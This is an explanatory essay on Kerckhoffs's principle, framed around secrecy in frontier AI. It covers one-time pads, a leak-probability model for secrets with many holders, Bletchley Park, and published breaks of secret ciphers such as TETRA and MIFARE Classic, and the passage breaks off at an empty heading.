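# Kerckhoffs's Principle and What Must Be Kept Secret in Frontier AI

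## What does Kerckhoffs's principle say?

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a system for encrypting messages must remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs (1835–1903), a Dutch-born linguist who taught German in Paris, stated it in January 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire* ("Military Cryptography"), where he advised the French army on what sort of cipher to adopt. Designers of encryption still follow his rule. The opposite approach, relying on the secrecy of a design, is called security through obscurity.

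The companies that build the most capable AI systems face a similar choice because they cannot guard everything they hold equally well. They have trained models, the methods and data behind those models, and a great deal of code and hardware. Whether any of these could serve as a key depends on what a key is in a cipher.

### Cipher, key and design

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back. The key is the small, replaceable secret that the cipher's security is meant to depend on. The design is everything else, including the algorithm, devices, code, and procedures.

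Take a method that anyone can look up. Number the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25. The two correspondents agree beforehand on a key of random letters, as long as the message. The sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 whenever the total passes 25. With the message DEFEND and the key WKSLGJ, the sum looks like this:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
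| Message | D (3) | E (4) | F (5) | E (4) | N (13) | D (3) |
| Key | W (22) | K (10) | S (18) | L (11) | G (6) | J (9) |
| Enciphered | Z (25) | O (14) | X (23) | P (15) | T (19) | M (12) |

The receiver subtracts the key from ZOXPTM and gets DEFEND. An enemy who intercepts ZOXPTM and knows the whole method still does not know which key to subtract. Subtracting ZVEPRC would give ATTACK, and subtracting IKEHCI would give RETIRE. Every six-letter word has a key that produces it, and nothing in the intercepted letters favours one word over another.

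Julius Caesar encrypted his messages by moving every letter three places along the alphabet. Because the shift was always three, Katz and Lindell point out in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023), the cipher had effectively no key, and anyone who learned the method could read the messages. If the correspondents chose the shift, it would serve as a key, but an enemy could try all 26 possibilities.

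That attack, brute force, works on any cipher that uses one short key for a lot of text, because the wrong keys produce gibberish and the right one produces sense. Most modern ciphers are of this kind, so they need more keys than anyone can try. A key of *n* bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1) has 2ⁿ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work. Suppose one machine tests a trillion keys a second:

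| Key length | Possible keys | One machine tries them all in | A million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 0.004 seconds | at once |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ years | 11 trillion years |

A secret can be very small and still be practically impossible to guess. A 128-bit key takes up sixteen bytes, about as much storage as a short first name and surname.

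A secure cipher needs a large number of keys, but that alone does not make it secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed substitute has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, more than an 80-bit key allows. Yet it can be broken with pencil and paper, because the most common symbol in a French message probably stands for E. The American mathematician Claude Shannon calculated in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that about 30 letters of an English message encrypted this way are enough to leave a single solution.

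### A cipher for a whole army

Since the Renaissance, ciphers had protected individual messages carried by couriers. Guillot (2013) argues in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* that the telegraph changed the task to protecting a whole communication system used by people at many levels. This change had taken place by 1883. France had also lost a war to Prussia in 1870, and German newspapers later credited the besiegers' success partly to the lack of a secure cipher between the army in Paris and the generals in the provinces. Kerckhoffs was not sure how far to trust the newspapers, but he was sure that the available systems were bad, because an experienced codebreaker would need less than an hour to find the key to some that French professors recommended.

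The French army mostly reserved ciphers for its commanders in chief, though General Lewal, one of its leading tacticians, wanted every general, regimental chief and post commander to have one. The army's standard tool was the code dictionary, a book that assigns a number to each word or phrase. In a commercial code of 1868 that Guillot describes, four digits gave a word's page and its place on that page. Such a book gives no protection once the enemy has a copy.

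For Kerckhoffs the difficulty was one of scale and time. Plenty of ingenious tricks will serve a few people who exchange letters for a while. Army commanders need a method that lasts indefinitely, they cannot renegotiate it whenever they like, and they should carry nothing that would help a captor read their dispatches. He set six requirements for that case, which Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, translates and which come to this:

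1. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.
3. Correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must suit the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to work it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

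Kerckhoffs reported that everyone accepted the conditions about telegraphs, portability and ease of use, and that only the others were disputed. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, find it ironic that computers have since made the uncontroversial half of the list largely irrelevant, while the disputed half has lasted. This slightly understates the importance of ease of use. Hirsch (2015), in *Kerckhoffs' Forgotten Principles*, thinks it may be the hardest of the six conditions to meet today, citing the encryption program PGP, which newcomers still struggled to use reliably.

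Kerckhoffs's principle, as it is now known, is the rule that a system must not require secrecy. By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the material part of the system, the tables, dictionaries or mechanical devices that people need in order to apply it. He expressly excluded the key, so a correspondence can still be kept confidential by keeping the key secret. An Austrian colonel had perfected a grille, a plate with holes through which the writer fills in the letters of a message. It allowed endless variations, but Kerckhoffs rejected it for war because its users would have had to keep the plate itself secret.

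His argument is about people more than mathematics. A system that must stay secret can be given to only a few people, which is why ciphers were reserved for commanders in chief. Kerckhoffs wrote that if too many individuals held the system, it could be compromised at every engagement in which one of them took part. He saw no need to assume corrupt clerks or disloyal subordinates, since a loyal officer could die on the battlefield with the code book in his bag. He would have condemned the code dictionary for this reason alone, and he had a precedent from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

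The war ministry was apparently thinking of replacing the dictionary. Kerckhoffs urged it to give up secret methods and accept only one that military schools could teach openly, that pupils could share with anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy. He also expected officers who had studied codebreaking to stop making the blunders that give away the keys of good ciphers.

Kerckhoffs's requirement that the key be short enough to memorize also assumes that the enemy may capture the equipment. Hirsch imagines a raid on an outpost in which the enemy takes the cipher equipment. That loss alone should not matter. But if the keys are too long to remember, the operators will have written them down, probably near the equipment, and the raiders will take both.

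### Unbreakable in practice, or unbreakable outright

Kerckhoffs expected the objection that no system can be completely undecipherable if the enemy may know the system. He agreed that a mathematically undecipherable system was impossible under that condition, but argued that a materially undecipherable one, which no enemy could break in practice, was possible and sufficient.

Others in the army asked even less of a cipher. They said it only had to hold out for three or four hours, because wartime orders lose their value by then, and the correspondents could always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive well beyond the day, such as one from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve him. He also pointed out that an enemy who has worked out one dispatch can immediately read every later one in the same key.

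Shannon gave cryptography a mathematical footing in 1949, and began by assuming that the enemy knows the system in use. Cryptographers have shortened this assumption to "the enemy knows the system", which they call Shannon's maxim. Shannon defended it first as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He also argued that if an enemy does not know which of three types of cipher a sender has used, the choice of type can be treated as part of the key. Hiding the type then multiplies the number of possibilities by three, which is less than the factor of four gained by adding two bits to the key.

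Shannon then proved that a cipher with a public design can be unbreakable outright. He defined perfect secrecy as the case in which intercepting a message leaves the enemy exactly as uncertain as before: for every message *M* and every enciphered text *E*, the probability of *M* given *E* equals the probability of *M* beforehand. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(M)\,P(E \mid M)}{P(E)}$$

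so the two are equal, whatever the enemy believed at the start, exactly when *P(E | M)* = *P(E)*. In words, every message must be equally likely to produce the text that the enemy sees. The small cipher above passes this test. There are 26⁶, or 308,915,776, possible six-letter keys, all equally likely, and exactly one of them turns DEFEND into ZOXPTM, exactly one turns ATTACK into it, and so on for every other message. The chance of seeing ZOXPTM is therefore 1 in 308,915,776 whatever the sender wrote. The proof nowhere relies on hiding the method.

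This cipher is the one-time pad. Hirsch notes that Frank Miller described it in 1882, a year before Kerckhoffs called such a cipher impossible.

Shannon concluded that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Any message must be able to turn into any of the enciphered texts, and one key turns a given message into only one text, so there must be at least as many keys as texts. There are also at least as many texts as messages. For an army, this means a random key as long as all its traffic, delivered safely in advance and never reused, which no officer could memorise. So Kerckhoffs was wrong about public designs in general but right about any that also met his requirement for a key that needs no written notes. Most ciphers in use today provide only the practical security he asked for.

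### Assuming disclosure is not the same as publishing

Katz and Lindell report that cryptographers now understand the principle as a demand that algorithms be public, and give good reasons for publishing them. Experts other than the designers can look for weaknesses, honest finders can report flaws before malicious ones exploit them, and industries can settle on common standards.

These arguments concern how designers discover their mistakes, whereas the 1883 requirement concerns what remains safe after the enemy has the design. A designer can meet it without showing the design to anybody. Guillot points out that the owner of a method that does not require secrecy need not describe it in public, and that armies still hide theirs. Kerckhoffs himself withheld the details of a design. At the end of the second part of his article, he announced that someone had submitted a new cipher device to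 the military telegraph commission, that it seemed to meet all his requirements, including the one about secrecy, and that propriety prevented him from saying more.

Kerckhoffs did want military schools to teach the army's cipher openly, so the misreading has some basis in the text. But he required a method that schools *could* teach without harm. Publishing a design does not make it meet that requirement. Caesar's cipher was no stronger after the Roman biographer Suetonius described it in about 110 CE.

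### Few holders and easy rotation

Concentrating the secrecy in a key has two advantages. The first is that a key can have very few holders, a holder being anyone who knows a secret or can copy it. Two correspondents can share a key that no third person has ever seen, whereas everyone who has designed, built, repaired or used a cipher machine like theirs is a holder of its design. The second is that a thousand pairs can use the same machine with different keys, so a pair that loses its key exposes only its own messages. Rosulek (2019) observes in *The Joy of Cryptography* that if the algorithm were the secret, each pair would need its own, and inventing even one good algorithm is hard.

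The other advantage is that keys can be rotated, meaning replaced with new ones so that the old key no longer gives access to what is protected from then on. If a key leaks, the correspondents can generate and share a new one, which is easier than developing, testing and distributing a new algorithm after a secret one leaks. Guillot concludes that the thing to keep secret is whatever is easiest to change. Petitcolas extends this to all security systems, arguing that any secret is a possible point of failure, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

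Changing the key does not protect old messages, since an enemy who has recorded last month's dispatches and then obtains last month's key can still read them. It also takes organisation. Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people who cite the principle often forget the clause about changing the key, but Kerckhoffs had doubts about that clause even as he wrote it. He thought the freedom to change keys was essential to any system, but also a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through the accidents of a long campaign.

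## Why do secrets held by many people fail sooner?

A key has few holders, and its owners can replace it quickly. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much each advantage helps.

### Five holders and five hundred

Suppose that each holder of a secret has a probability *p* of leaking it in any given year, through malice, carelessness or bad luck, and that no holder's behaviour affects another's. One holder keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − *p*. Two holders both keep it with probability (1 − *p*)², and *N* holders all keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To last *t* years, the secret has to get through *t* such years in a row, so

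$$P(\text{still secret after } t \text{ years}) = (1-p)^{Nt}$$

People and years have the same effect here. Ten holders for one year carry the same risk as one holder for ten years. With *p* at 1%, a figure that serves only as an illustration, the formula gives these results:

| Holders | Chance of surviving one year | Half of such secrets are out after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 69 years |
| 5 | 95% | 14 years |
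| 50 | 61% | 17 months |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50 days |

The last column is roughly 0.69/(*Np*) years. For 500 holders to keep a secret as long as five, each would have to be a hundred times more reliable. Vetting, training and the threat of prosecution all improve reliability, but probably not by that much.

### How long a leak does harm

A leaked secret does harm until its owners replace it, which is a matter of changing the key if a key leaks but of rebuilding the whole system if the design does. If leaks are rare, multiplying how often they happen by how many days replacement takes and how much damage each day of exposure does gives a good estimate of the expected loss. If leaks are frequent, the system may be exposed most of the time, and it is better to calculate that share directly. A secret that lasts *S* days on average before it leaks, and then takes *R* days to replace, is exposed for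 *R*/(*S* + *R*) of the time.

Compare a key that five people hold, and can replace within a week of a leak, with a design that 500 people hold and that takes two years to rebuild. If *p* is still 1%, the secret lasts about 20 years on average with five holders and 73 days with 500. The table gives the resulting exposure per year, along with the two mixed cases:

| | Replaced in a week | Replaced in two years |
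|---|---|---|
| 5 holders | 8 hours | 33 days |
| 500 holders | 32 days | 332 days |

If each day of exposure does the same damage, the design loses its owners over 900 times as much as the key. Having few holders cuts the loss about tenfold when replacement is slow, and quick replacement cuts it by about as much when there are many holders. Assuming equal daily damage understates the gap, because a leaked design affects everyone who uses it, while a leaked key affects only one pair of correspondents.

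The week has to include the time it takes to notice the leak, and an enemy who has stolen a key has good reason to hide the theft. Correspondents can limit the damage by changing their key on a fixed schedule. If they change it on the first of every month, a thief cannot use the stolen key to read next month's messages, even if nobody has noticed the theft. Nobody rebuilds a cipher machine every month as a precaution. However, scheduled key changes work only if the correspondents keep to the schedule, and Kerckhoffs doubted that they would.

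### Leak rates from three scandals

Good data on *p* are scarce. The best-known attempt to estimate it comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to know whether the plots in popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed hidden for so long. For a constant number of conspirators, his equation for the probability *L* that the plot has come out by year *t* is

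$$L(t) = 1 - e^{-t\varphi}, \qquad \varphi = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Here *φ* is the chance that at least one of the *N* conspirators leaks within a year, and Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year. His equation and the simple formula give nearly the same answers when *Np* is small, but they differ when it is large because *φ* can never exceed one leak a year. With 500 holders and *p* at 1%, a secret has a 37% chance of surviving the first year under Grimes's equation, against 0.7% under the simple formula.

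Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then:

| Secret | People | Years hidden | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 245,000 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
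| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

All three rates are far below 1%, and Grimes used the lowest for his predictions. Even at that rate, only about 2,500 people can share a secret for five years with less than a 5% risk of exposure. For ten years the limit is 1,257 people, and for a century it is 125. A faked Moon landing known to all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years. The simple formula gives 1.8 years.

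The cap on *φ* also makes the results depend on the unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) counted in weeks and found that an imagined cover-up by 2.1 million telecoms employees would be 95% likely to fail within 20 weeks. If he had counted in years, as he did in 2016, the chance of failure would have taken at least three years to reach 95%, however many people were involved.

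Three days after the 2016 paper was published, a commenter on the journal's website pointed out a mistake in it (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). Grimes had extended his equation to groups whose members gradually die, and his curves for the probability that the secret had already leaked rose and then fell. That probability cannot fall, because a leaked secret cannot become secret again. In his *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced *tφ* with the integral of *φ* over time, which can only grow. Under the corrected equation, a single event with about 1,328 participants, aged 40 on average, reaches a 5% risk of exposure within ten years. The figures for groups of constant size did not change.

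The estimates of *p* are a bigger problem than the equation. There are only three, and the highest is 60 times the lowest. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the headcounts guesswork. The figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, but perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the programme. If 300 did, the leak rate was a hundred times higher than Grimes's estimate. On the other hand, Grimes could only use secrets that had come out, which biases the estimates upward. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that never came out. Grimes thought his generous headcounts probably outweighed this bias, which may be right but can't be checked with these data.

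Hagen's other main objection is that leaks often change nothing. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described the NSA's access to the company's data in 2006, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. Little happened until 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden produced proof. This is a good point about political scandals, but it matters much less for ciphers. An enemy who obtains a key can try it on an intercepted message and see whether the result makes sense, without having to convince a newspaper.

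Hagen also thinks that the Tuskegee study refutes Grimes. It ran for 40 years, from 1932 to 1972, but Grimes counted only the 25 years after penicillin became an effective treatment, because he judged that the study was not unethical before then. Hagen rejects that judgement and argues that if one secret of this size lasted four decades, others could too. Hagen is right that they could, but Grimes's argument does not require such secrets to be impossible. At his lowest leak rate, 6,700 people have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years. The study was also an unusual secret, since the researchers published their findings in medical journals during it.

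The two agree on the central point. Hagen accepts that, other things being equal, a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed, but adds that other things are seldom equal.

### A large secret that lasted

Bletchley Park was the headquarters of Britain's codebreaking agency in the Second World War. Its staff read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine and many other messages, and the resulting intelligence was known as Ultra. According to British Heritage's *Top-Secret ULTRA* (2000), 12,000 people worked there. Smith (2021), in *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, estimates that about 10,000 more worked for the separate service that intercepted the messages. Yet the British public learned of Ultra only in 1974, 29 years after the war, when a former intelligence officer, Frederick Winterbotham, published his memoirs. The historian Harold Deutsch was astonished by how little people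 had speculated about Allied codebreaking before then.

If each of 12,000 people had a 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance of such a long silence would have been about 1 in 10^1,500. At Grimes's lowest rate, it would have been about one in four. So Bletchley Park shows that *p* can be far below 1%, or that the assumption of independent holders can be badly wrong, more than it contradicts the model.

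Historians' explanations for Bletchley Park's secrecy include both security training and compartmentalization. *Security at Bletchley Park* (siginthistorian, 2022) describes how all recruits signed an extract from the Official Secrets Act on arrival and again on leaving. From 1942, they also heard a security lecture in their first week, which covered what to say when friends asked about their work. The agency compartmentalized its secrets so that people learned only what they needed. Messengers, maintenance workers and caterers were told nothing about its purpose, so fewer than 12,000 of the staff could have given away the whole secret. The Open University's *The Bletchley Park connection* adds that the intelligence itself went only to the highest army commanders on each front.

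Keeping the secret after the war took more work. Aldrich (2004), in *Policing the Past*, shows that British officials did not expect it to last, because a historian who compared German and British records would notice how quickly the Allies had reacted to enemy moves. They therefore told official historians the secret, ordered them not to reveal it, and screened the memoirs of generals and ministers. The officials wanted to protect their methods for use against future enemies, and feared that Germans who learned of Ultra would say they had not been fairly beaten. Aldrich also reports a more practical motive, which was that other governments kept using Enigma and similar machines after the war, and Britain and the United States kept reading their messages. By the 1970s those machines were wearing out, so there was less to protect.

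Most of these measures affected everyone at once, which changes the arithmetic. Suppose *p* is 0.01% in half of all organizations, which are disciplined, and 1.99% in the other half, which are lax. The average is still 1%, but a secret with 500 holders now has a 48% chance of surviving its first year, instead of 0.7%, because nearly all the secrets in the disciplined organizations survive. About 11% last for thirty years, while practically none would if the 500 holders were independent. When holders share the same habits, loyalties and laws, some secrets with very many holders will last for decades, and an outsider cannot easily tell in advance which ones.

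People within one organization also differ in how likely they are to leak. In a group of 500, suppose that 495 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year and the other five each have a 10% chance. Those five account for about half of the risk. At Bletchley, Henry Hayward, the senior security officer, found that most breaches came from "chatterboxes and letter writers", but when he had the staff's letters read for a week or so at a time, he never found a serious breach. Aldrich attributes the disclosures that finally broke the silence to insiders with status and friends in high places. In 1972 the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman published an account of wartime deception, a closely related secret. The security services wanted to prosecute him, but the foreign secretary, who had studied at Masterman's college, refused to allow a prosecution. Winterbotham's book followed two years later,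 and the government chose not to oppose it.

Parts of the secret had also come out before 1974. In 1967 a Polish book described the breaking of Enigma, though few people noticed, and a French one followed in 1973. The Soviet Union knew far earlier, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, passed it decrypted messages. For a military secret, a wartime leak to another state matters more than later leaks to the public, and a study of public exposures, like Grimes's, will tend to miss such leaks.

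### Copies and devices

Grimes's model covers only leaks by the people involved. According to siginthistorian, paper was by far the greatest security problem at Bletchley. Forty or fifty thousand enemy signals arrived every day, and staff kept secret papers in cupboards so poorly made that someone could reach into many of them while they were locked. The agency took its waste paper to a local mill to be pulped under supervision, but other rubbish went to the council tip, and careless staff kept putting waste paper in the wrong bins.

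Secrets can also leak through documents whose owners have grown careless or died. In the early 1960s a journalist borrowed a wartime Chiefs of Staff paper from a retired general and mislaid it, and it turned up at an auction in New York. Robbins objects on similar grounds to Grimes's treatment of conspirators who die, since their letters and files may survive them.

Copies and devices fit easily into the simple formula. If there are *M* of them, and the enemy has a probability *q* of getting the secret out of each one in a year, then

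$$P(\text{still secret after } t \text{ years}) = (1-p)^{Nt}(1-q)^{Mt}$$

If five people hold a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the probability that it stays secret for the year is 95%. If the secret is also built into a thousand machines in the field, each with a 0.1% chance of giving it away, the probability drops to 35%. Dismissing four of the five people would raise it only to 36%. An army that builds a secret design into every cipher machine it issues has this problem no matter how few people understand the design.

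## What happened to ciphers whose designs were kept secret?

Since the 1980s, manufacturers have sold millions of phones, travel cards, door locks and car keys that use secret ciphers. Anyone can buy one of these products and study its cipher, so their history is a good test of how long a design stays secret once it is on sale.

### TETRA police radio

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, emergency services and armed forces use in over 100 countries. Railways, pipelines and power grids use it too. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued it in 1995 and published most of it, but kept its four ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, secret. Only approved manufacturers could see them, after signing a non-disclosure agreement and promising to protect their radios against reverse engineering (working out a hidden design by examining the product).

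In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe how they reverse engineered an ordinary Motorola radio. The radio kept the ciphers in an encrypted file that only a protected part of its chip could open. The researchers used a programming error in the radio's command interface to take over its main processor. They then took over its signal processor, because nobody had configured the barrier between the two. They worked out the file's key by giving the chip meaningless data to decrypt thousands of times and measuring how long it took, which depended slightly on the key. They didn't have to break the file's encryption, which was AES, a cipher whose design is public.

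Researchers recovered the secret designs of TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3. TEA1, the version for general use, takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits. A single graphics card tried every 32-bit key in 52 seconds. Trying every 80-bit key at the same speed would have taken about 460 million years.

The researchers told the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre in December 2021 and waited until July 2023 to go public, so that manufacturers had time to prepare updates for some of the flaws. No update can repair TEA1 while keeping it compatible with existing radios, so the owner of a TEA1 network has to update or replace every radio, or add another layer of encryption.

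Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, defended the group's choices in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that export controls had ruled out a full-strength TEA1, and that governments had strongly recommended secrecy for national security reasons. He knew of no attacks on TETRA, expected users with high security needs to add their own encryption, and called obscurity "a way of maintaining security". He also thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier.

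That last claim is hard to accept. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that could search all the keys of a 56-bit cipher, which has 16.8 million times as many keys as a 32-bit one. The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence, since Murgatroyd agreed that an intelligence agency would not announce that it was reading TETRA traffic. Export controls explain the short key but not the decision to hide its length. Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that an openly 32-bit key would also have met the rules.

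Later in 2023, about 30 member organizations of ETSI agreed unanimously to publish the ciphers, as Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reports. The decision covered the original four and three new ones, TEA5 to TEA7, which ETSI had also meant to keep secret. All seven were public by the end of 2024.

### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card made by NXP, formerly Philips Semiconductors. Passengers in London and the Netherlands have used it to pay for public transport, and many offices have used it to control their doors. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) reports that NXP had sold over a billion MIFARE cards of all types and that about 200 million of the Classic type were in use. The card's cipher, CRYPTO1, has a 48-bit key and a design that had stayed secret for 14 years.

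Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, recovered an RFID card's secret cipher mainly from photographs of its chip. They dissolved the plastic cards in acetone, polished away the chip's layers, and photographed each layer through a standard optical microscope. The chip contains several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types of gate, so once the researchers had identified one gate of a type, software could find the others of that type. They then looked for the 48-bit register that the cipher had to contain, found it in a corner of the chip, and traced its wiring. The photographs did not show how the key and the card's serial number entered the register, so the researchers altered both and recorded which combinations still led a card to accept the reader.

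Garcia and colleagues knew some of these results but never opened a chip. They built a device for about €40 that could imitate a card and listen in on real ones. By varying what it sent to a reader and recording the replies, they worked out the rest of the cipher and how the card and reader identify each other.

CRYPTO1's 48-bit key has 281 trillion possible values, and Nohl and colleagues could try them all in under 50 minutes on 64 programmable chips. Garcia and colleagues could find the key in less than a second on an ordinary computer, after one or two login attempts with a reader. Each bit that CRYPTO1 produces depends on only 20 of the 48 bits in its register, all in odd-numbered positions. An attacker can therefore reconstruct the bits in odd and even positions separately, with about half a million candidates for each, and then match the two lists.

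Secrecy had protected the card until then. The key was too short, but nobody could test keys without knowing the cipher. *The (in)security of proprietary cryptography* (Verdult, 2015) reports that many ministries, military bases, banks, nuclear power plants and prisons quickly replaced their cards once the design was public. Some of the weakness was avoidable. Nohl and colleagues estimate that a 64-bit cipher with better random numbers would have fitted in the same chip area.

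### Ten other secret ciphers

Verdult's thesis covers many more such ciphers, ten of which are in the table. A dash means that he does not give the date of introduction or say how the design became known. The details of iClass, an access card that has sold over 300 million units, come from *Wirelessly Lockpicking a Smart Card Reader* by Garcia, de Koning Gans and Verdult.

| Cipher or system | Introduced | Exposed | Route | What analysts found |
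|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC4 (software) | 1987 | 1994 | Anonymous leak | Several weaknesses, but fairly secure if used with care |
| A5/1 (mobile phones) | – | 1994 | Rough design posted online | An eavesdropper with moderate computing power can find the key |
| ORYX (mobile data) | 1995 | 1999 | – | An attack takes about 2¹⁶ steps instead of 2⁹⁶ |
| DST (car keys) | – | 2005 | Reverse engineering | The 40-bit key is short enough to search |
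| KeeLoq (car and garage remotes) | – | 2006 | Reverse engineering | Thieves who extract the master key can copy a remote from a few signals |
| DECT (cordless phones) | – | 2009 | Reverse engineering | An eavesdropper can decrypt calls |
| iClass (access cards) | 2002 | 2011 | Reverse engineering | The master key of the "high security" version takes 5 seconds to find |
| GMR-1 (satellite phones) | – | 2012 | Reverse engineering | An eavesdropper can decrypt calls |
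| SimonsVoss G1 (door locks) | 1997 | 2013 | Reverse engineering | An intruder can open a door without finding the key |
| SimonsVoss G2 (door locks) | 2007 | 2013 | Reverse engineering | A few seconds near a lock are enough to copy a user's credentials |

Both dates are available for five of these, and for TETRA (1995 and 2023) and the MIFARE Classic (1994 and 2008, with 1994 calculated by counting back the 14 years). The delays between the two dates are 4, 6, 7, 9, 14, 16 and 28 years, with a median of 9 years and a mean of 12.

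These figures measure the time until the public learned of a design, and others may have known it much earlier. After extracting the TETRA ciphers, Meijer and colleagues heard that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already obtained TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum group had found the same weakness in TEA1 but did not intend to publish it. In *Practical Cryptanalysis of Real-World Systems* (2013), Driessen thinks some people might have known about the weakness of GMR-1 for more than a decade before his team announced it. After the announcement, journalists in Syria, Afghanistan and Iraq contacted him, afraid for their safety. They had been using satellite phones because they assumed that local regimes could not listen in.

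### Do secret designs get out?

All twelve of these systems are on record only because their secrets got out, as with the three scandals that Grimes studied. This selection bias matters most for military and government equipment that outsiders cannot buy, which is almost absent from the record.

The TETRA cipher TEA4 stayed out of public view for almost thirty years, until ETSI published it. Meijer and colleagues did not recover it, because hardly anyone used it and Motorola did not offer it.

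The record also omits some of the flaws that researchers have found. Verdult and two colleagues analysed Megamos Crypto, a widely used car immobilizer, and found serious weaknesses. In June 2013 the High Court in London barred them from publishing the details. When Verdult submitted his thesis two years later, the chapter on Megamos contained little more than a digital fingerprint of their paper, which would let them prove later that they had written it. The Bochum group's knowledge of TEA1 would also have stayed private if the Dutch team had not found the same flaw.

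The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a secret design in a popular product on open sale will probably come out within a decade or two. The number of copies matters less than one might expect. Every MIFARE Classic card contains the same cipher, so a billion cards did not offer a billion independent chances of a leak. It mattered more that anyone could get a card and that somebody with the right skills eventually tried to extract the cipher. Extracting a cipher from a chip has also become cheap. Most people thought only well-funded professionals could do it, but Nohl and colleagues used acetone, fine sandpaper or polishing emulsion, a microscope and largely automated image analysis.

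### Are secret designs weak?

Most of the ciphers in the table failed badly. But researchers choose targets that look breakable, and a broken cipher makes a better paper than a sound one, so secret ciphers as a group are probably stronger than the ones in the table.

A fairer test is to look at ciphers that became public without anyone having to attack a product. Six of the ciphers here did: somebody leaked RC4, ETSI published TEA4 to TEA7, and the US government declassified Skipjack.

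The National Security Agency (NSA) designed Skipjack in secret for the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls that it began promoting in 1993. Users would have had to share every key with the government, and the project ended around 1996 after strong public opposition. The government published the cipher in 1998. Verdult reports that analysts soon found minor weaknesses and ways to attack shortened versions of it. A 2002 paper proposed an attack on the full cipher, but its author later published a much weaker attack without mentioning the first. Verdult found no practical attack and judged the design careful. However, Skipjack has had less scrutiny than a widely used cipher would get, because the Clipper project had ended before the cipher was published and many cryptographers lost interest.

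The results for the other five are mixed. RC4 has known weaknesses, but Verdult considers it much more secure than most secret ciphers if its users set it up properly. Alich and colleagues report that TEA4 and TEA7 have an effective key length of only 56 bits, which is short enough to search easily today. They describe no comparable weakness in TEA5 or TEA6, though outside experts have only begun to examine the TETRA ciphers. Two of the six are clearly weak, apparently on purpose. Six is a small number, but the result is very different from the table's.

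Skipjack suggests that a designer with enough expert reviewers can make a sound cipher in secret. Verdult agrees that proprietary ciphers are not insecure by definition, and says that governments and armies can hold internal contests in which independent teams eliminate weak designs. But this is expensive and takes years and many cryptographers, resources that most makers of locks and travel cards do not have.

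Secrecy also makes it easier to sell a product that informed buyers would reject, such as TEA1 or Legic Prime. Legic Prime is an access card that has protected military sites, power plants and hospitals. Its scheme had no secret key, only a secret method of scrambling the data, much like Caesar's cipher. Once researchers knew the method, they could copy a card from a distance.

iClass did have a key, but its standard version used one master key for all customers worldwide, and every reader contained a copy. That key had as many copies as the design did, and replacing it would have meant changing every reader. It was a key in name, but it had neither of the advantages that make a key worth relying on.

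### Does publication get flaws found?

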